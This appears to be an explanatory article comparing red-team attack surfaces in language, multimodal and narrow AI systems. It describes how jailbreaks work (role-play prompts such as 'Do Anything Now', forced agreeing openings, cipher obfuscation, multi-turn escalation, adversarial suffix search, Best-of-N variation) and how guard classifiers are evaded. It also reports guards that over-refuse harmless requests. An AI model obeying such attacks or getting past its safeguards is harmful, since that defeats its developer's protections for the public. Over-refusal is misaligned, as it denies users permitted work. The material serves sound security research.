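# How attack surfaces differ between language models, multimodal models and narrow AI systems in red-team testing

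## Three kinds of system and what can be attacked in each

Red-team testers attack an AI system on behalf of its developer, its owner or an outside evaluator, to find its failures before others do. They work on the system's attack surface, which consists of all the points at which an attacker can influence the system and the harmful results that influence can produce. The attack surface varies greatly between kinds of AI. A chatbot and a program that recognises road signs may both be neural networks, but their inputs and outputs differ, so a tester who has learned to break one has not necessarily learned much about the other.

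Adversarial machine learning, the research field behind this kind of testing, is older than chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first evasion attacks, in which an altered input causes a classifier to make a mistake, to work from 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently showed how to compute such inputs for neural networks. Much of the field has since moved on to language models. According to *Position* (2025), a paper critical of the field's progress, the problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

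### Following an input through each system

A narrow system has one task and a fixed set of outputs. In a car's road-sign recogniser, for example, a camera photographs the sign, software shrinks the image to a fixed size, and a neural network computes a score for each label on its list (stop, give way, speed limit 50 and so on). The label with the highest score goes to the rest of the car. An attacker can change the sign before the camera captures it, or the image file afterwards. An attacker who can also run the recogniser repeatedly can use its outputs to learn which changes are working. But no attacker can use the input to make the recogniser produce anything that is not on the list. The worst result is a wrong label, and how bad that is depends on what the car does with it.

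A language model takes text and generates text. In a bank's customer-service chatbot, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the bank's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and perhaps a help page that the software fetched because it seemed relevant. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats this process until the answer is complete.

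Much of the chatbot's vulnerability comes from that single sequence. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nothing in it separates the instructions from the data, a flaw they compare to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A customer can therefore type text that competes with the bank's instructions, which the taxonomy calls a direct prompting attack. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Somebody who never talks to the chatbot can plant instructions in the help page, which is called indirect prompt injection. The output also matters more than it does in the sign recogniser, because the chatbot can write any text, and if the bank has connected it to tools, such as a program that looks up accounts, that text can set off actions.

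Text is harder for an attacker to work with than images. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 1/255 without anyone noticing, but words are discrete, and swapping one for another may change what the sentence means. Gradient methods, which calculate the most damaging small change to each input value, apply directly to pixels. An attacker working with text has to search among whole tokens or write the attack by hand.

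A multimodal model is a language model that also accepts images, audio or video. Somebody photographs a letter from a landlord and asks an assistant what it means. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks on such systems, write the processing as a chain of three operations:

- Encoding: Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ)
- Fusion: Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ)
- Output: Y = g(Z)

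Here X₁ might be the photograph and X₂ the typed question. Each has its own encoder E, a network that turns the pixels or tokens into a vector (a list of numbers meant to capture the content). The fusion step f joins the vectors into one representation. Simple designs place them side by side, and others use attention, which can weight parts of the image according to the words of the question. The decoder g, the language-model part, then generates the answer.

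An attacker can target any of these stages. Developers often reuse an encoder from earlier image or audio work, along with its weaknesses. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Dong and colleagues used encoders they had full access to to compute misleading images, then used the images to make Google's Bard chatbot, whose internals they could not inspect, describe them incorrectly. At the fusion stage, an image whose vector is close to that of a forbidden instruction can carry the instruction past a filter that checks only typed words. The decoder is vulnerable to competing instructions, as a language model is, but here the instructions can also arrive inside an image.

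The evidence is mixed on whether redundancy between inputs, such as a picture and its caption, helps protect multimodal models. Vassilev and colleagues cite some papers that found these models more resilient, but also attacks that succeeded by altering only one modality and attacks on several modalities at once. Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds attacked inputs with their correct answers to the training data, and it may become prohibitively expensive as the combinations of modalities multiply. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. The smaller number of audio studies is not evidence that audio is safer.

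### Goals, access and NIST's division

A tester has to decide what would count as a successful attack. The attacker may want a wrong output, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit; forbidden content; control over what the system does next, such as making it send an email the user never asked for; or private data. NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy covers most of these goals with older categories from computer security: integrity (the system misperforms), privacy (it leaks data), and availability (it slows down or stops working). Taking control falls mostly under integrity.

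The current edition of NIST's taxonomy dates from March 2025, and NIST plans to keep updating it. The taxonomy mainly distinguishes predictive from generative AI. Most predictive models learn a boundary between classes, while generative models produce text, images or other content resembling their training data. For predictive AI, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, it covers poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, and adds the attacker goal of misuse, which means getting round restrictions that the owner has placed on the outputs. The predictive half omits misuse because a system like the sign recogniser, which is allowed to output "speed limit 50", has no such restrictions to get round.

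Language models and multimodal models are generative, and narrow systems are mostly predictive. A Go program chooses from a fixed list of legal moves, so it is narrow in the same sense as the sign recogniser, even though it does not sort things into classes. Real products mix the two kinds. When a general model does a predictive job, such as judging whether a review is favourable, it can pick the wrong answer from a fixed set as well as fail in the ways a generative model can. Many chatbots also run behind a guard classifier, a separate narrow model that screens inputs or outputs and brings the weaknesses of predictive AI into a generative product.

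The attacker's access matters as much as the goal. White-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each input value. Black-box attackers see only outputs. If the system returns confidence scores, they can estimate the gradients from many queries. If it returns only the final label, they have to search along the boundary where the label changes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the network's design without its weights. An attacker can also build the attack on their own model and rely on it transferring to the target, which worked against Bard. White-box tests are worth running even on systems whose weights are secret, because they measure the worst case.

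Attacks can be digital, altering the file or data stream, or physical, altering an object. A physical alteration has to work despite changes in distance, viewing angle and lighting, and within the limits of the camera. In an early success, Sharif and colleagues misled face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. Actual criminals seem to use simpler methods, which a red team that ran only gradient attacks would miss. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the study identified 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. The face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

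Data poisoning, model extraction and training-data leakage threaten narrow, language and multimodal systems alike. In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data, sometimes with a hidden trigger (a backdoor) that changes the model's behaviour only when it appears in an input. Developers of large generative models scrape much of their data from the web, so an attacker can poison it by buying some of the domains that a published dataset links to and replacing their content. Multimodal models can also inherit a backdoor from a shared component. In one experiment that Jain and colleagues report, Liu and Zhang put a backdoor into a vision encoder, and it affected the models that reused the encoder. In model extraction, the attacker submits queries and uses the answers to learn the model's design or weights, or to build a copy that behaves much like it. Attackers often use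 the copy to prepare stronger white-box attacks. Leakage from a classifier can reveal whether a particular record was in its training set, while a language model can reproduce the record itself, for instance by completing a passage from its training data with the real phone number or email address that followed.

### The adversarial example and its size limit

The attack with the clearest mathematics is the adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong or attacker-chosen output. Write F for the model, x for the input, y for the correct answer, δ for the alteration and L for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets more wrong. The attacker's problem is to

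maximise L(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single input value, so no pixel can change by more than ε. Other versions limit how many values change or the overall length of the change. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer replaces y with that answer and minimises the loss.

A small ε keeps the true answer fixed, so that any change of label is an error. Without the limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and the new label would be correct. This works well for images but less well elsewhere. A malware author can change any number of bytes as long as the program still runs, and someone typing a jailbreak has no size limit.

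Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why tiny changes can have large effects, and it is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of the input values, w·x. Adding δ to the input adds w·δ to the score. Within the limit, the attacker's best move is to push every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. Every term then adds to the total. With n input values and a mean absolute weight of m, the score grows by

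ε × m × n.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255 and the limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range. The sign recogniser's image has 150,528 values, so with a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the score moves by (8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 47.

Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 to that total on average, so the total is large because there are so many of them. On a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the same limit and the same weights would move the score by only 0.25. If every weight has a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and the attacker picks the sign of each change at random, the terms mostly cancel and the score of the large image typically moves by about 0.12. This is why a system can cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail against a computed change that is no larger. Whether 47 is enough to flip the label depends on how far ahead the correct label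 was.

An attacker can approximate a deep network as a weighted sum near a given input, using the gradient of the loss as the weights. The fast gradient sign method uses this approximation to compute the change to the input in a single step: δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL). Goodfellow and colleagues first tried it on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the linear approximation is exact. With ε set to 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes to the images were large and visible, but people could still read the digits. A deeper network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

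The linear explanation has difficulties when applied to deep networks. It assumes that the network behaves linearly between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that it failed. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, also gives evidence against the linear explanation. It reports error rates of around 63 to 69% for the one-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for size limits from 2 to 32. If the score changed linearly, one would expect a sixteenfold larger limit to raise the error rate much more than that. Another explanation is that networks rely on features that predict the label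 but that people do not perceive. The attack works on both linear and deep models, although its formula is exact for the former and only a guide for the latter.

### Counting successes

For a classifier, the natural measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly under attack. In the experiment on ten digits, robust accuracy was 10.6% (an error rate of 89.4%). Goodfellow and colleagues raised it to 82.1% (an error rate of 17.9%) with adversarial training. But each figure holds only for the attack used, and a stronger attack may lower it. Tramèr and colleagues, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, got past 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one. A reported robust accuracy is therefore best treated as an upper bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that attackers can often reduce even systems with better-than-human accuracy to the level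 of random guessing.

Query count is the number of times the attacker has to run the target before the attack works. Two attacks may both succeed nine times in ten while one needs 200 queries and the other 200,000, and a provider that watches for suspicious traffic is much more likely to stop the second.

The usual measure for generative systems is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined how published jailbreak studies compute it. The studies report the share of goals, usually forbidden requests, that were met, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. They also differ in how many tries they allow for each request.

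Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreak methods on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. One method scored 31% and the other 89%. The method with 31% had searched for a string to add to each request and then drawn a single response. The method with 89% had run each request under 49 settings of the model's sampling, drawn 8 responses under each, and kept the most promising of the 392. If a request has a probability p of succeeding on one try, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

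1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

For p = 0.01 and K = 392 this comes to 98%, so a request that fails 99 times in 100 is almost certain to count as a success if it is tried 392 times.

A high success rate may not require a sophisticated method. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and gave them unaltered to the 7B version of the same model. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In the earlier comparison, plain requests with a single response had a success rate of 31% on this model, and the best of the 17 methods reached 88%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of that method's apparent advantage over plain requests could come from making more attempts.

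The judge is a further source of error. Somebody, or more often some program, has to decide whether a response counts as harmful. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that are equally vulnerable, with α at 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. Because its mistakes fall differently on the two, one system measures 60% and the other 46%. The choice of requests can mislead as well. The set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids. A classifier test mostly escapes these problems, since a stop sign is a stop sign and nobody has to judge the answer.

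A chatbot with an attack success rate of 60% and a sign recogniser with a robust accuracy of 40% are not necessarily equally weak, even though both failed six times in ten. The chatbot's figure might count a success if any of 50 tries produced forbidden text, as scored by a fallible judge, while the sign recogniser's might come from a single computed change to each image of at most 8/255 per pixel. Researchers can use such figures to rank attacks or models within one study that applies one counting rule, but not to compare different kinds of system.

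### Breadth and depth

Comparing kinds of system requires different terms. Breadth is the number of distinct harms an attacker can provoke. Depth is how completely and persistently one weakness defeats the system at its own task. The paths traced above suggest the hypothesis that language models and multimodal models are broadly exposed because they can output almost anything, while narrow systems have fewer but deeper weaknesses because they can fail only by giving a wrong answer, which defeats their sole purpose.

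Published attacks on chatbots, assistants that accept images and speech, road-sign recognisers, a Go program and a malware detector can test whether weaknesses are broad but shallow in language models and deep in narrow systems. If a single method unlocks nearly every forbidden request and keeps working after the developer's repairs, the language model's weakness is deep as well as broad, at least if refusing such requests is part of its task. If retraining fixes a weakness in a narrow system, that weakness was shallow. Multimodal models are the hardest to classify in advance. An image encoder gives attackers another way in, but this doesn't necessarily let them cause a new kind of harm. Only tests that send the same requests through both text and images can separate the two effects.

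## Text jailbreaks against a language model, with and without guard classifiers

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and, on much less data, to refuse certain requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that text jailbreaks exploit two faults in this process, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

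Competing objectives arise when a model's different kinds of training favour different answers. Wei and colleagues showed this by telling GPT-4 to begin its answer to a harmful request with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training penalises a model for refusing a harmless instruction, so GPT-4 wrote the phrase. A helpful answer was then the most likely continuation, because people rarely agree to something and then decline in the next sentence. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. In another experiment, they gave it rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and it answered requests for advice about crime. When they reversed the rules, it gave no forbidden answers.

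Mismatched generalisation arises because a model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training. A large model learns to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form, so the model never learned to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues then used the two causes to design attacks on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They tested the attacks on 32 requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team material, and on another 317 that GPT-4 had generated and that both models refused when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' material, which had informed the models' safety training. An attack counted as a success if the answer was on topic, whether or not it was accurate.

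This shows that the two causes are a good guide to building attacks, but it is weaker evidence that they explain every other jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques a model can resist individually, support the mismatched generalisation explanation.

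### The main families of attack

Role-play and persuasion jailbreaks rely mostly on competing objectives. The widely shared "Do Anything Now" prompts gave ChatGPT dense instructions for playing a character, so refusing meant dropping the role. Other prompts present a harmful request as education or research.

Obfuscation relies on mismatched generalisation. The attacker rewrites the request, for example in a cipher, with synonyms or in another language, so that the model can still interpret it but its safety training did not cover that form.

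In multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps. Both causes probably contribute to its success. No single message looks much like the requests that the model learned to refuse, and the model's earlier answers make another answer more likely than an abrupt refusal.

People can write all of these by hand. The results tend to be readable, and the same wording often works for many requests, which is unusual for adversarial examples. The remaining family, automated token search, is closer to the attacks on image classifiers.

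### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request as it was and wrote a program to find a string of tokens to add after it. The program looks for the suffix that makes an agreeable opening, one that repeats the request, as probable as possible. Their objective is to

minimise L(x₁:ₙ) = −log p(x\*ₙ₊₁:ₙ₊ₕ | x₁:ₙ)

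over all choices of the suffix tokens. Here x₁:ₙ is the whole input, including the system prompt, the request and the suffix, and x\* is the target opening, which is h tokens long. The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the opening has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the product is about 0.001 and the loss L is 6.9. If a better suffix raises each probability to 0.9, the product is 0.35 and the loss falls to 1.1. The objective leaves the rest of the answer open. Zou and colleagues found that a model which has begun by agreeing usually goes on to produce the forbidden content.

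Because tokens are discrete, the program has to search for the suffix. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to test them all. There are 20 × 31,999, or roughly 640,000, ways to change even one token, and testing each one requires running the model.

The program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. For each position in the suffix, it estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss and keeps the most promising ones. It then picks a random batch from these shortlists, runs the model on each candidate to get the true loss, adopts the best one and repeats. To get a suffix that works widely, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over many requests and several models, adding a new request each time the suffix worked on the current ones.

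The method got Vicuna, an open-weight model, to produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. It also made Vicuna output an exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, the older method it extends. The suffixes also worked on models whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the attack transferred so well to OpenAI's models. If so, the transfer rates partly measure how closely two models are related, and Claude's low rate doesn't show that it was forty times harder than OpenAI's models to attack by other means.

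### Claude behind constitutional classifiers

Text jailbreaks differ greatly in their inputs, but they all need the model to output forbidden content, so a filter on the output can catch them however the attacker phrased the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two guard classifiers around Anthropic's Claude. One scores the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token, and the software cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold. The software cannot take back text the user has already read, so the output classifier has to predict from the first part of an answer whether the whole will be harmful.

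The name refers to a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic used a model without safety training to generate example requests and answers from this list. It then created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. To guard against a new kind of harm, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

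Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting approaches that reliably bypass the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They worry about a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, who would need help with many steps and could not check the answers. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to such a person.

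Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about such weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer against a checklist of what an unrestricted model would have included, and an answer counted if it earned at least half of the unrestricted model's score.

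None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by that standard, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Over 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten could have given quite different results.

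The grading was a weak point. Long, rambling answers could earn points by touching on many checklist items, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. This would make the guards look weaker than they were. On the other hand, participants were paid once they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

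Sharma and colleagues also illustrate how much partial success might help an attacker. They treat the best participant's six out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a weapons process. In a simplified version of their calculation, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker gets one try at each. An attacker who can retry a failed step with a different jailbreak would do better.

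A more serious limitation is that the guards in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make a chatbot nearly unusable. Anthropic therefore trained a second, cheaper pair of guards covering only chemical weapons. Automated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of the training data succeeded 86% of the time without guards and under 5% of the time with them. The guards added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human red-teaming tested only the first pair of guards, although people often quote them alongside the second pair's figures.

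Success rates depend heavily on which attacks go into the test. Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the prompts from the human test against different versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no guards | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input guard | 2% |
| Safety training and both guards | 0.5% |

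The rate without safety training is low because participants often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards, so even a model that complied gave little harmful detail. Still, within this sample, safety training reduced the rate by only about two points, and the guards removed most of the rest.

Anthropic let anyone with jailbreaking experience try the system on a public demonstration site from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*.

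### The later version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further red-teaming found four universal jailbreaks against an implementation of the two-guard design. The jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours' work each. The researchers then built three successors to the design. The first replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. This was more robust but used 50% more compute. A two-stage version runs a lightweight classifier on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a better classifier.

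The production version replaces the lightweight first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As Claude generates each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside Claude's network and converts it into a probability of harm. Claude has already computed those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

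Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
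| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found very few vulnerabilities. At the two-guard system's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance alone. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38%. But their own two-guard system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall in refusals came before the new design.

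In an estimated 1,736 hours, no participant found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues also define one as a strategy that works on a majority of the queries in a domain, and the single high-risk vulnerability produced answers to at least six of the eight questions.

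Results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### The guard as a second attack surface

A guard classifier is a narrow system, even when its developer built it from a language model. It can fail only by letting harmful content through or by blocking harmless content. An attacker who wants forbidden content from a guarded product has to get the model to answer and the guard to let the answer through, much as a malware author needs a file that both works and evades the detector.

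Meeting both conditions can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older guards on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%. This drop gives some protection, since a wrong answer about a weapon may be worse than no answer for someone who cannot check it. But one attack lowered accuracy much less than the other, which suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less still.

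Adding a guard also creates new places to attack. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise attackers can use abilities that the model has and the mechanism lacks. A small guard around a large model has this problem. A probe that reads the large model's internal activations may be less vulnerable, and Cunningham and colleagues did find that a probe's errors overlapped less with those of separate classifiers than the classifiers' errors overlapped with each other.

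The software that connects the guard to the model can also fail. In the 2025 test, a bug contributed to one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could also try to trigger the guard, for instance by planting suspicious text in a page that the model will read.

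### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This finding does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because the testers, the targets and the threshold for success were different.

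Jailbreaks now take much more effort in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

Jailbreaks take hours only for the best-defended topics. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, contrasts about 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Wei and colleagues had predicted that scale alone would not solve the problem, and the institute attributes the differences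 between systems mainly to how much effort their developers put into defence.

The Decoder reports that in 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was secure. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, expert hours will be a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is.

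Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict guards because the underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* claims that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also concedes that someone will probably find one eventually and that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant.

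A narrower bypass had already led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Techzine agreed in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* that the bypass was minor, but acknowledged that it knew little about the specifics. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

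Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak starts at 0 if it gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon bypass would rate at or near the bottom. Outside testers would still have to confirm such ratings, since a developer has an interest in low scores for its own product.

### Whether guards solve the problem

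Anthropic's guards have made universal jailbreaks much harder to develop in the subjects they cover. In other subjects, protection depends on the model's own training or on other guards. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are not meant to catch fraud and scams that involve no hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found uneven coverage even within a single category of misuse, with some systems answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

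Wider coverage tends to mean more false refusals. At a rate of 0.05%, a service that handles 10 million queries a day would wrongly refuse 5,000 of them. The refusals also vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off one of Fable 5's guards shortly after release. A weaker model answered instead, and the problem was gone within days.

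Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly successful jailbreak would reach only harmless material. It also blocks penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Better classifiers would not let Anthropic allow only the legitimate requests, because a professional and a criminal can send identical ones, and Anthropic would need to know who is asking to tell them apart.

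Developers can also look for misuse after it happens. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation just after answering and flags suspicious ones for review. On Fable 5, it caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with another classifier, the figures would not include a jailbreak that both missed.

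None of this helps much once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the guards, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the trained refusals as well. The developer cannot repair copies that other people already have. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The institute mentions early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but it is not yet clear how precisely developers can do it.

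## The same text attack carried into images and speech

A chatbot that accepts images and speech should refuse a forbidden request whether a user types it, photographs it or says it aloud. Testers can check this by running the same attack through each type of input. Hughes, Price and colleagues did this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), using a black-box method that requires no skill in writing prompts.

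### Vary, sample, score

The attack program randomly changes the appearance of a forbidden request while keeping it intelligible, then sends it to the target model. Another model, here GPT-4o, grades the answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is harmless, the program makes a new random change and tries again, up to N tries in total. It doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose the next change.

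For text, the program scrambles letters inside words, changes capitalisation and alters a few characters. For images, it writes the request on a picture and varies the font, size, colour and position of the writing, as well as the coloured blocks behind it. A short typed instruction to follow the picture accompanies the image. For speech, it varies the speed, pitch and volume of recorded requests and mixes in noise, music or other voices.

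Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A request counted as a success if any variation produced relevant information, even if incomplete. People reviewed the answers the automatic grader flagged.

With 10,000 variations of each typed request, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers sent each request once, unchanged, the success rates were 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 7,200 variations for images and speech, so the table also gives the text results at that number.

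| Model | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71% (Realtime voice version) |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 67% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 33% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61% | 46% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48% | 25% | 59% |

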